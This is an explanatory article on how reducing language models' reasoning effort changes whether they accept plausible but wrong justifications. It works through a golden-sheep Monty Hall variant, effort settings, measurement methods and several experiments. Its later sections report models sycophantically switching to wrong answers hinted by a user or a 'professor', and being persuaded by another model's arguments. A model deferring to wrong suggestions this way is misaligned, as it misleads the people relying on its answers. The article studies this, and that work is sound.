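# How reduced reasoning effort affects whether language models accept plausible but incorrect justifications

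## What a plausible wrong justification is, and how reasoning effort is cut

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before the final answer, many recent models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they try approaches, abandon some and check results. Reasoning effort is the amount of computation a model spends on this trace, usually measured in tokens. Users often reduce it to save time and money.

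A plausible wrong justification is a set of reasons that seems sound but has a false step, a missing step or an inference that does not follow. A model accepts one if it adopts the conclusion or rates the reasons as correct. The reasons may come from a user, another model or the model itself.

### The golden sheep

The Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, is a good source of such arguments. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to show a goat, then offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times in three. The first pick has a one-in-three chance of being right, and seeing a goat doesn't change that, because the host can show one whatever the contestant picked. The other closed door therefore has a two-in-three chance of hiding the car.

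In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave a range of language models a disguised version of the puzzle. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to have it back, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep, not the car. The host knows which doors hide sheep but cannot tell the two animals apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, and the contestant sees that this sheep is the ordinary one. The models were asked whether the contestant should switch, stay, or not care.

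The contestant should stay. *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), a companion collection with worked solutions, derives this from Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the chance of each possibility before the evidence by the chance of seeing that evidence if the possibility is true, then rescales the products so they add up to one. The evidence here is the ordinary sheep in the open doorway.

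| The first door hides | Chance before the host moves | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Product | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| the car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| the ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the first door hides the golden sheep, the other two hide the ordinary sheep and the car. The host never opens the door with the car, so the host must show the ordinary sheep. If the first door hides the car, the other two hide the sheep, and the host shows the ordinary one half the time. If the first door hides the ordinary sheep, the host can only show the golden one, which did not happen. The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives the last column. Staying wins with probability 2/3. Switching wins only if the first door hides the car, which has probability 1/3.

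A plausible but wrong justification for switching is that, as in the classic Monty Hall problem, the first pick has a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize. The host has opened a losing door, so the remaining door must have the other two-thirds chance, which makes switching the better choice. Several of the models that Avena and colleagues tested answered "switch".

The argument fails at "therefore" because it leaves out a premise it needs, that the host would have shown a losing door whatever the first pick was. This is true in the classic game, where the host avoids the prize. In the disguised game the host avoids the car, and might well have revealed the prize, which is the golden sheep. If the golden sheep is behind the first door picked, the host is certain to show the ordinary sheep. Otherwise the host shows it only one time in four (half the time if the car is behind that door, never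 if the ordinary sheep is). Seeing the ordinary sheep is thus four times as likely if the first pick was right, which raises the odds that it was right from 1 to 2 to 2 to 1.

What makes the argument so tempting, I would guess from its form alone, is hard to pin on any false sentence about doors.

The classic reasoning is still correct that the car is behind the other closed door two-thirds of the time, so a contestant who follows it will usually win the car instead of the sheep.

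### Four properties of a justification

A justification can have a right answer. It can have right steps, meaning true premises and inferences that follow. It can be plausible, so that a reader who does not check it closely would believe it. And it can be faithful, which means that the reasons it gives are the ones that in fact produced the answer. None of the four guarantees the others:

- "Stay, because the host is trying to lure the contestant away from the golden sheep" has the right answer and a false step, since the host has no idea that there is a golden sheep.
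- A model that derives 2/3 for staying and then enters "Switch" in the answer field has right steps and a wrong answer.
- "As in the classic problem, switching wins" is plausible, with a wrong answer and a wrong step.
- The solution to the classic problem has a right answer and right steps, and most people who first met it found it implausible.
- A model that remembers "stay" from its training data and then writes out Bayes' rule has given a correct and plausible justification that is not faithful.
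- A model that answers "switch" because the puzzle resembles Monty Hall, and gives that as its reason, has been faithful and wrong.

The Monty Hall problem is a documented example of the fourth case, and it shows that plausibility depends on the reader as well as the argument. *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* (2024) describes how most respondents rejected the published solution, often vehemently. Even the mathematician Paul Erdős doubted it until he saw an empirical demonstration.

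Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, cites earlier work by Petrov and colleagues on olympiad problems, in which leading models often failed to produce valid arguments even when their final answers were correct. A plausible but wrong justification can therefore lead to a correct answer, and an experiment that grades only final answers will not detect that the model accepted it.

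Faithfulness matters because a longer reasoning trace may not improve the answer if the trace is rationalisation, meaning reasons written for a conclusion the model had already reached on other grounds. Those reasons may still be correct, as with the model that remembered "stay".

### Ways to cut effort

Users, experimenters and developers have six main ways to make a model reason less:

- Effort levels. The user picks a setting such as "low" or "high", and the model reasons less or more in response. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of its developer documentation, describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".
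- Token ceilings. The software that runs the model stops the output at a fixed number of tokens, usually counting trace and answer together.
- Thinking off. The model starts on its answer without a trace, because the developer offers a switch or because an experimenter has filled in a dummy trace.
- A trace stopped early. The experimenter lets the trace run to some length, closes it and makes the model answer from what it has written so far.
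- Prompts for brevity. The prompt asks for fewer steps or names a token budget in words, and nothing enforces the request.
- Training for short traces. The developer rewards short traces during reinforcement learning, or trains the model further on concise examples, so that brevity becomes the model's habit.

A ceiling on output works differently from an effort level. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the ceiling as a hard cutoff that does not change how the model allocates its thinking. A model that reaches it while still thinking returns a truncated or empty answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* also warns that a user can pay for reasoning tokens and receive no visible reply, and OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start out. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models also have a ceiling on the reasoning trace alone, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes as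 a soft limit, so the token count can land somewhat above or below it.

Developers' documentation from the second half of 2026 shows which settings some leading models offer. The OpenAI rows draw on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Developer | Model | Effort levels | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | no |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | no |
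| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | a setting skips thinking before the reply, up to high effort |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | yes, up to high effort |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | no |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | no |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | yes, with "none" |
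| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | no such level |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high | no |

So thinking can't be turned off in the strongest models in the table. Experiments that compare thinking on with thinking off have to use smaller or older models, or models with public weights, where the experimenter controls the text that the model continues.

The same effort level can mean different things on different models. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces a different amount of thinking from the same level on Claude Sonnet 5. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its levels as relative guidelines with no strict guarantee about tokens. The effort a model spends can therefore differ from the effort a user requests. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude at low effort skips thinking on simple tasks. That could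 matter for a puzzle like the golden sheep, which looks like an easy question with a famous answer.

A model can continue to reason even when its reasoning setting is off. Google Cloud notes that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text in its visible output when its thinking budget is zero.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, show how much the method of cutting reasoning effort can matter. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a public model that learned to reason from the traces of a larger one. To turn thinking off, they filled its trace with a single sentence declaring the thinking finished, and the model went straight to a written solution. To stop a trace early, they closed it at the token limit and inserted the words "Final Answer:". On problems from AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, with a limit of 700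 tokens, the model scored 51.3 with thinking off and 28.9 with thinking on. This is likely because 700 tokens are too few for a normal trace to reach an answer but enough for a short solution. With around 3,500 tokens and a single attempt, the model did better with thinking on.

These scores count correct answers to ordinary problems that include no wrong justifications, so they don't show how cutting reasoning effort affects whether models accept such justifications. They do show that "less effort" is not a single condition, because two runs with the same token limit can leave a model with a finished short argument or an unfinished long one.

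### Two predictions

On one view, models use reasoning to check a first answer. That answer comes quickly, from resemblance to familiar problems or from a suggestion in the prompt, and the model can use the reasoning trace to test it. In the golden-sheep problem, this means going through three cases and working out what the host would have done in each. A model without room to do this has only the resemblance to rely on. This view predicts that models accept more wrong justifications as effort falls, with the steepest increase where the false step takes some work to find. The increase should also be larger than the loss of accuracy that the same model shows at low effort when the prompt contains no bad argument.

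The results on plain problems in Avena and colleagues' study fit this view. They ran eight pairs of model configurations, each pair with thinking on (at medium effort) and off. Average accuracy was 0.96 on fifty textbook exercises and 0.59 on twenty counterintuitive ones. Thinking made a modest difference on the textbook exercises and a much larger one on the counterintuitive set, with Mistral Large 3 as the exception. They suggest that explicit reasoning works as a form of internal verification. But the prompts in that comparison contained no justification for the model to accept or reject, so any bad argument had to come from the model itself.

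On the other view, reasoning is often rationalisation. The model settles on an answer early because of the resemblance or the suggestion, then gives reasons for it in the trace. A model that has already chosen "switch" can use a thousand extra tokens to explain fluently why the two-thirds probability passes to the other door. If this view is right, cutting effort may change nothing, because the model reached its conclusion before it began reasoning. Cutting effort may even help, since a shorter trace gives the model less opportunity to build a case for a wrong answer and then rely on it. The same study also offers some support for this view, because thinking gave no clear protection once the prompt contained a wrong suggestion.

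The predictions differ most clearly on whether acceptance rises or falls as effort is reduced. A rise favours checking, and a fall favours rationalisation. A flat result is harder to interpret. Rationalisation predicts it, but it would also appear if the model could not find the false step at any level of effort, or if the error was so obvious that the model caught it without a reasoning trace. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter needs to know whether the model can solve the same problem at the same effort without being shown a wrong argument.

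Both views could be right about different cases. A model might check an argument when a short calculation would reveal the error, and rationalise when the conclusion is familiar and no single line looks false. The golden-sheep argument fits both descriptions, because working through three cases is enough to show the error, but the argument also closely resembles a correct solution found in many textbooks and web pages.

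## How effort and acceptance are measured

To compare these predictions, an experimenter has to measure how much a model reasoned and how often it accepted a wrong justification. The effort setting and a plain count of wrong answers are poor guides to these two quantities.

### Requested and realised effort

A token ceiling resembles a doctor's prescription. The dose is what the patient swallows. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave several models the same 30 short decision scenarios under different ceilings on thinking, and logged the reasoning tokens that each call used. The averages per call were:

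| Ceiling requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude never exceeded a ceiling, but it stayed far below the larger ones, so raising the ceiling eightfold produced only about 40% more reasoning. GPT-5.1's amount of reasoning hardly changed. Kraishan sent the calls through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and the gateway converted each ceiling into an effort level because OpenAI's reasoning models accept only levels. The ceilings did not limit DeepSeek-R1's or Qwen3's reasoning. At a ceiling of 1,024 tokens, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's ran over, and both models still reasoned when the ceiling was zero.

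GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at three of the four requested ceilings, so plotting acceptance against the ceiling would give a flat line whether or not effort affected acceptance. Kraishan instead measured effort by the tokens each model actually used. The finding that decision biases did not reliably shrink with more reasoning therefore covers only the ranges the models produced, up to roughly 800 tokens for Claude and 225 for GPT-5.1.

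Asking for brevity in the prompt gives even less control. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small public model, to keep its reasoning under a stated number of tokens on grade-school maths problems. With a limit of 256, it used 433 on average and exceeded the limit on 82.5% of the problems. With limits of 512 and 1,024, it averaged 667 and 735. A larger model from the same family averaged 397, 479 and 565 under the same three limits. Both models tended towards a length that seemed to depend on the problem, and accuracy barely changed. An experiment that used these limits as its effort conditions would vary Qwen3-8B's average reasoning length only from 433 to 735 tokens, on problems where 433 were already enough.

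In experimental psychology, a manipulation check tests whether a setting changed what it was supposed to change. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran one on GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two public OpenAI models with low, medium and high effort settings. They divided the average trace length at high effort by the average at low effort. The ratio was close to 1.0 on arithmetic and small on most of the other tasks. They conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, while training determines how the model distributes tokens across problems. The ratios may be small partly because the problems were easy, since the limit doesn't affect a model that finishes before reaching it. Either way, if low and high effort produce the same trace, equal acceptance rates don't show whether effort affects acceptance.

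Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the older token budget as a maximum that Claude might not use in full, especially above 32,000 tokens. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Fable 5.1 and several related models don't accept token budgets, so effort levels are the main control. Claude sometimes skips thinking at low effort, so an average of 300 tokens could mean 300 on every call, or 600 on half of them and none on the rest. These two cases would give quite different results if a model accepts wrong justifications mostly when it skips thinking, so a study should report the share of calls without thinking as well as the average.

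Experimenters who control the text that the model continues can also set a minimum amount of reasoning. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) describes inserting the word "Wait" whenever a trace ends too soon, and counting only thinking tokens as effort. This controls the amount of reasoning more tightly, but it complicates research on wrong justifications because "Wait" is a cue to reconsider, which hints to the model that something may be wrong.

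An accurate token count doesn't show how a model used the tokens. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compares effort levels in agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many turns. On the τ²-bench benchmark, agents at higher effort used more tokens but took about the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, they also took more turns. An agent that receives a wrong justification for a code change could use the extra tokens to reread the argument, or to run another test that shows the change doesn't work. An agent that runs the test might catch the error without being any better at judging arguments.

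The experimenter assigns the requested budget, but the model determines how many tokens it actually uses, and it tends to write more on questions that are hard for it. The model may also be easiest to mislead on those questions. If so, longer traces will correlate with more acceptance even where reasoning makes the model less likely to accept a bad justification. Kraishan reduces this problem by fitting a separate trend for each scenario. It seems safest to compare the assigned settings and use the token log to confirm that they produced different amounts of reasoning.

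### Truncated and empty answers

A hard cap on output limits the tokens a model uses, but it cuts off some replies before they reach an answer. Verma gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 grade-school maths problems under a range of caps. A cap of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of replies, and accuracy was 51.55%. Raising the cap to 512 reduced the share cut off to 3.0%, and accuracy rose to 92.04%. In a separate run with thinking on and a cap of 256, the reasoning trace used all 256 tokens and left no answer text. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program found some correct numbers in the unfinished traces.

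The same program could also record a wrong number. If a user suggests that the answer is 42, the model might restate the suggestion to check it, then run out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. A program that takes the last number in the text will record 42, and the experimenter will count this as an acceptance.

A low token limit can stop a reasoning model from returning any safety rating. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1 and reply with only a number. With a limit of 16 tokens, all three used every token on hidden reasoning and returned nothing for any prompt. With a limit of 500, each gave a valid rating for at least 99 prompts and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly.

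In an earlier screen with the same small cap, Leong's software recorded empty replies as 1.0, the most dangerous rating. Twelve of 31 models therefore seemed to rate everything as unsafe, and Leong at first suspected their training. If the software had used 0 as its default, it would have passed every harmful prompt that got an empty reply.

Software that grades justifications can count an empty reply as acceptance if it searches for the word "incorrect" and treats any other reply as approval. A study that caps reasoning effort might then report a steep rise in false acceptance consisting of replies that contain no judgement. The error is harder to spot when the experimenter measures acceptance as lost accuracy, because an unfinished answer is scored as wrong.

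Subtracting a baseline won't fix this if the cap cuts off more replies in one condition than in the other. Leong estimated that half of o3's replies were valid at a cap of 46 tokens for simple, harmless prompts, and at 117 tokens for harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that an attacker adds to fool a classifier. The experiment does not separate the effect of the suffix from those of harmfulness and length. Still, a wrong justification gives the model more to work through than the question alone, so it could plausibly cause more truncation at the same cap.

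High effort can cause truncation too. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort generated 30,000 to 61,000 reasoning tokens in a single call and reached its 64,000-token output limit before finishing the answer. The experiment used medium effort for that model instead.

After a pilot in which long reasoning cut off the visible reply, Kraishan reserved a fixed allowance for the answer on top of each thinking budget. OpenAI marks a reply that hits the limit as "incomplete", so the experimenter can count it separately. Discarding these replies would bias the result in another direction, since the questions that exhaust the limit are likely to be the hard ones. It is better to calculate the acceptance rate twice, counting every incomplete reply first as an acceptance and then as a rejection. If the lowest possible rate at low effort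 is still above the highest possible rate at high effort, incomplete replies can't explain the difference.

### Acceptance as a changed answer

In many experiments the model answers a question on its own, then answers it again in a fresh conversation where the prompt also contains a wrong justification. There are two common ways to express the effect:

- The switch rate is the share of questions that the model gets right unaided, at the same effort, on which it then gives the suggested wrong answer.
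- The relative loss of accuracy is the drop as a percentage of unaided accuracy. Avena and colleagues calculate it as (accuracy with the suggestion ÷ accuracy without it × 100) − 100, so −50% means that accuracy has halved.

When the model judges the justification directly, the equivalent measure is the false acceptance rate, which is the fraction of wrong justifications it accepts.

The unaided run has to use the same effort as the run with the justification, because low effort also makes models worse at ordinary questions. A model that gives the wrong answer at low effort after reading a wrong justification might have given the same answer without it. How much accuracy drops at low effort is hard to predict. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that in every model family it covers at several effort levels, the returns from more effort diminished sharply beyond a moderate level, and accuracy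 sometimes fell.

Here is an invented example:

| Effort | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with a wrong justification | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 80% | 10 | 11% |
| Low | 70% | 50% | 20 | 29% |

Comparing only the misled runs, 80% against 50%, would suggest that low effort makes the model 30 points easier to mislead. But 20 of those points are there without any justification in the prompt. The difference-in-differences removes them by subtracting one loss from the other:

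(70 − 50) − (90 − 80) = 10 points

So the wrong justification costs 10 points more at low effort than at high effort.

It is less clear whether the model has become more gullible, because the answer depends on the scale. The justification lowers the odds of a right answer from 9:1 to 4:1 at high effort and from 7:3 to 1:1 at low effort. This divides the odds by 2.25 and 2.33 respectively, so on this scale the justification has about the same effect at both levels. Accuracy falls further at low effort because the model was less sure to begin with. That 10-point difference is what matters to someone who cares about the number of wrong answers. The odds may be the better guide to whether reasoning protects against bad arguments in particular, and by that measure it gives hardly any protection here.

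The 10-point difference could also be due to chance. If each of the four accuracies came from 100 questions and the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference-in-differences would be about 8 points. Each accuracy would need nearly 300 questions for the effect to reach twice its standard error. Using the same questions in every condition helps because some of the variation cancels out, but question sets can be small. Avena and colleagues ran their 20 counterintuitive problems four times per model, which makes the score on each problem more reliable but doesn't increase the number of problems.

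The switch rate avoids part of the baseline problem because it excludes questions the model gets wrong anyway. But models often give different answers to the same question on different runs. If a model has a 70% chance of getting any question right, then on a second run it will miss, on average, 30% of the questions it got right the first time, even with no argument in the prompt. To correct for this, the experimenter can run the bare question twice and count how often the model gives the same wrong answer without the argument.

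The switch rate also covers different questions at each effort level. At low effort, the model gets fewer questions right unaided, and those are probably the easier ones, where it may be harder to mislead. This would make low effort look safer than it is. Restricting the comparison to questions the model gets right at both levels removes this bias, but the result then applies only to fairly easy questions.

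None of these measures shows whether the model believed the reasons or just deferred to the suggested answer, which would be sycophancy. A control prompt that suggests the same wrong answer without reasons can help tell the two apart, and Avena and colleagues included one.

### Poorer discrimination or greater leniency

When an experimenter asks a model directly whether a justification is correct, the false acceptance rate can mislead if it stands alone. A model that approves everything has a false acceptance rate of 100%, yet no particular argument has fooled it. The test therefore needs sound justifications as well. In the following invented example, a model judges 100 right rationales and 100 wrong ones at each effort level:

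| Effort | Right rationales accepted | Wrong rationales accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Low | 95 | 45 | 1.77 | −0.76 |

At low effort, the model accepts more than twice as many wrong rationales, but it also accepts more of the right ones, so some of the change could come from the model approving rationales more readily in general.

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a judge distinguishes right rationales from wrong ones and how readily it accepts rationales overall. It assumes that the perceived soundness of each rationale falls on a single scale, and that the scores for right and wrong rationales form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with right rationales scoring higher on average. The judge accepts every rationale above some threshold. Discrimination, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two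 curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A negative c means that the judge is lenient.

If H is the share of right rationales that the model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.282 standard deviations, so z(0.90) = 1.282. At high effort, z(0.20) = −0.842, which gives d′ = 1.282 + 0.842 = 2.12 and c = −(1.282 − 0.842) ÷ 2 = −0.22. At low effort, z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.45) = −0.126, so d′ = 1.77 and c = −0.76. The lower d′ means the model is worse at telling the rationales apart, and the lower c means it is more lenient.

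Most of the rise from 20 to 45 accepted wrong rationales comes from the more lenient criterion. By the same formulas, the model would have accepted about 38 if only the criterion had moved, and about 25 if discrimination had fallen to 1.77 while the criterion stayed at −0.22. A stricter instruction might move the criterion back, though the model would then also reject some sound rationales. It is less obvious how an instruction could restore discrimination.

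A lower criterion doesn't have to mean that the model's standards have changed. Suppose a model accepts every rationale in which it finds no error. At lower effort it finds fewer errors, so it accepts more of the wrong rationales and about as many of the right ones as before. This lowers both d′ and c. The view that reasoning is a check predicts that d′ falls at low effort, and it is compatible with a fall in c. A fall in c without a fall in d′ would not support it.

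Some of this depends on the bell curves having equal widths. Wrong rationales may vary more than right ones, because some errors are obvious and others are very hard to spot. If so, d′ will change even when only the threshold moves. An experimenter can test for this by asking for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no, which gives several thresholds from the same judgements. The formulas also fail when a model accepts all or none of the rationales of one kind, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count. Detection rates also vary with the type of error and the wording of the prompt, so a d′ from one test does not apply to another.

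For a user, the more relevant number may be the share of accepted rationales that are wrong. This depends on how common wrong rationales are. If they make up a share p of all rationales, the formula is:

share of accepted rationales that are wrong = pF ÷ [pF + (1 − p)H]

When 10% of all rationales are wrong, the share of accepted rationales that are wrong is 0.02 ÷ 0.83, or 2.4%, at high effort and 0.045 ÷ 0.90, or 5.0%, at low effort. At low effort, the model accepts 45% of wrong rationales, but only one in twenty of the rationales it accepts is wrong. If half of all rationales were wrong, as in the invented test, the shares would be 18% and 32%.

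When a model checks its own work, low effort makes it produce more wrong rationales and also makes it worse at catching them. If the share of its rationales that were wrong rose from 10% at high effort to 30% at low effort, the share of wrong rationales among those it accepted would rise from 2.4% to about 17%.

### Where wrong justifications come from

All of these measures require justifications that the experimenter knows to be wrong, preferably with a known error in a known place. The experimenter can write them by hand, add errors to correct ones, or collect incorrect ones that models have produced. This choice can influence how strongly effort appears to affect acceptance.

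Writing justifications by hand gives the most control over the type of error, including missing premises like the one in the golden-sheep argument. Avena and colleagues wrote justifications with fallacies that matched common human biases about probability, and introduced each as the user's own opinion. But writers pick errors that they find tempting themselves, and a model may have seen a famous fallacy refuted many times in its training data. If so, it will reject the argument at any effort level, and effort will wrongly appear to make no difference.

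The experimenter alters a sound justification by making one step false and deriving the later steps correctly from it. In the correct solution to the golden-sheep puzzle, if the first door hides the car, the host shows the ordinary sheep with probability 1/2. Suppose the experimenter changes this probability to 1 and adds that the host always has the ordinary sheep available. The products for the golden sheep and the car are then both 1/3, so each has a probability of 1/2, and the conclusion is that switching makes no difference.

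This method suits measuring d′ because it pairs each wrong rationale with a correct one of about the same length and style. But if the experimenter changed the 1/2 and left the later lines alone, the text would contradict itself, and a model could reject it without understanding the puzzle. The errors also tend to be in a single line, where a model with enough tokens to check each step is likely to find them. Altered rationales may therefore make effort seem more helpful than it would be for arguments whose overall approach is wrong.

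Mistakes collected from models are closer than hand-written ones to what users will encounter. For each problem, Avena and colleagues took a wrong answer, with its reasoning, from the best-performing model among those that had failed it. These justifications lowered accuracy far more than the hand-written ones. Avena and colleagues suggest this is because a model's mistakes resemble correct answers in language and structure. Choosing the best-performing model probably contributed too, since strong models' errors are likely to be harder to spot.

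The experiment tested the same group of models that had produced the mistakes, so a model could receive its own earlier error. If it repeats the error, it may have accepted the argument, or it may have failed the problem again in the same way. Collecting mistakes by their wrong final answers also leaves out bad arguments for right answers. To include those, someone has to read the reasoning and find the false step, and may overlook it.

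How much reasoning effort the model used when it made the original mistake could also matter. An error made with thinking off may be a slip that a little checking would catch, while an error at the end of a long trace remained despite whatever checking the model did. Extra effort would look less useful when tested on errors from long traces than on errors made with thinking off.

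## Experiments that give the model a wrong justification

The most direct way to compare the two predictions is to put a wrong justification in the prompt and vary how much the model reasons. Avena and colleagues came close to this in June 2026. They added misleading opinions to their 20 counterintuitive probability problems and ran the same eight pairs of model configurations, with thinking on and off, so effort had only two levels.

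### Misleading opinions about probability puzzles

After each problem, the prompt gave a wrong answer as the user's own opinion. There were three versions of this opinion, and each lowered average accuracy:

| What the user's opinion contained | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer alone, chosen to match a common human bias | 11% |
| The same answer with a fallacious argument written for the experiment | 7% |
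| A wrong answer with its reasoning, both from a model that had failed the problem | 34% |

Accuracy fell in every configuration. Average accuracy on these problems was 0.59 without any suggestion, so the losses were roughly 6, 4 and 20 percentage points.

Each of the 20 problems counts for five points. The gap between the bare answer and the written fallacy is about half a problem, too small to show that adding reasons made the wrong answer less convincing. The 20-point loss equals four problems and is harder to attribute to chance.

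That larger loss may not be due to the reasoning alone, because the versions also suggest different answers. The bare answer and the written fallacy both suggest a mistake that people typically make. The third version suggests a mistake that a fairly strong model made, and other models may be inclined to choose that answer even without reasons. Avena and colleagues didn't test the model's wrong answer alone, so their results can't separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the argument.

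Thinking did not clearly protect the models against the suggestions. It had improved their unaided answers to the same problems, so this result can't be explained by the problems being too hard at both levels of effort. The result is therefore some evidence for rationalisation.

Avena and colleagues make their remark about thinking while discussing losses in percentage points, and how much it counts depends on whether losses are measured in points or relative to unaided accuracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrong argument lowers accuracy by 20 points with or without thinking, and that thinking raises unaided accuracy from 45% to 75%. Thinking then gives no protection in points, but the relative loss falls from 44% to 27%.

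With only 20 problems, a real effect is also easy to miss. If the benefit of thinking had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across problems, the average benefit would have a standard error of about 9 points. Thinking would have to prevent errors on nearly four of the 20 problems before its benefit was clearly distinguishable from noise. Testing more models wouldn't fix this, because the problems would be the same.

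The written arguments mixed logical, interpretative and computational errors. A model that thinks first might catch an arithmetic error but miss a misreading of what the host knows, and an average over both would show little protection. The problems are also unusual, because Avena and colleagues chose them to mislead intuition. Models may find it much easier to resist a wrong argument about an ordinary textbook exercise.

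### One model arguing with another

Thinking gave models some protection against wrong arguments in an experiment from *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and kept those a model answered correctly. They then showed the model a message in which another model argued for a wrong option. The persuasion rate is the share of these questions on which the model adopted that option.

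Three of the tested models could run with or without thinking: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B-Instruct. Turning thinking on in the model that received the message lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 points on average, and by 10.4 points when the message also included the persuader's reasoning trace.

Thinking may have helped more in that case because there was more persuasion to resist. Adding the trace made reasoning models about 21 points more persuasive. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the trace with other material. The padding, random tokens and repeated conclusion were as long as the trace they replaced:

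| Added to the persuader's message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own trace | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's trace on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding was almost as persuasive as reasoning, and repetition was more persuasive than reasoning. The content still mattered, because adding another model's trace made the message less persuasive than adding no trace. That trace may often have contradicted the message by arguing for a different option.

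This makes the 10.4-point result harder to interpret. A model that resists a long message may have found the false step in it, or may just be less influenced by length. Only finding the false step would be evidence that reasoning works as a check on justifications.

The 3.4-point result may understate the benefit of thinking, because the questions a model gets right with thinking on probably include harder ones. Even so, the benefit is small, and it is an average over three models from 2025.

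Differences in the arguments may explain why the results differ from those on the probability puzzles. In the MMLU experiment, the persuader had to defend an option the experimenters had picked, whether or not there was a good case for it. In the probability experiment, the most damaging arguments came from models that had tried to solve the problem and failed. The flaw in an argument written to defend an arbitrary wrong answer is probably easier to spot than the flaw in a failed attempt.

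### Hints without reasons

Many more experiments give the model a wrong answer without any argument for it. They can test whether reasoning makes the model less likely to defer to that answer, but not whether reasoning helps it find a false step in an argument.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, used about 3,000 questions with known answers, on subjects including mathematics and common misconceptions. The hint came either from the user ("I think the answer might be…") or from an authority, a Stanford professor. The prompt told the model either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. The following table covers questions that the model had answered correctly without a hint, and gives the share on which it switched to the wrong answer in the hint:

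| Model | User's hint, direct answer | User's hint, with reasoning | Professor's hint, direct answer | Professor's hint, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

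Reasoning made five of the six models harder to mislead, often much harder. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the user's hint more than twice as often when it reasoned. Its rate also rose on questions it had originally got wrong, from 25.2% to 45.3%, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to a few unusual questions.

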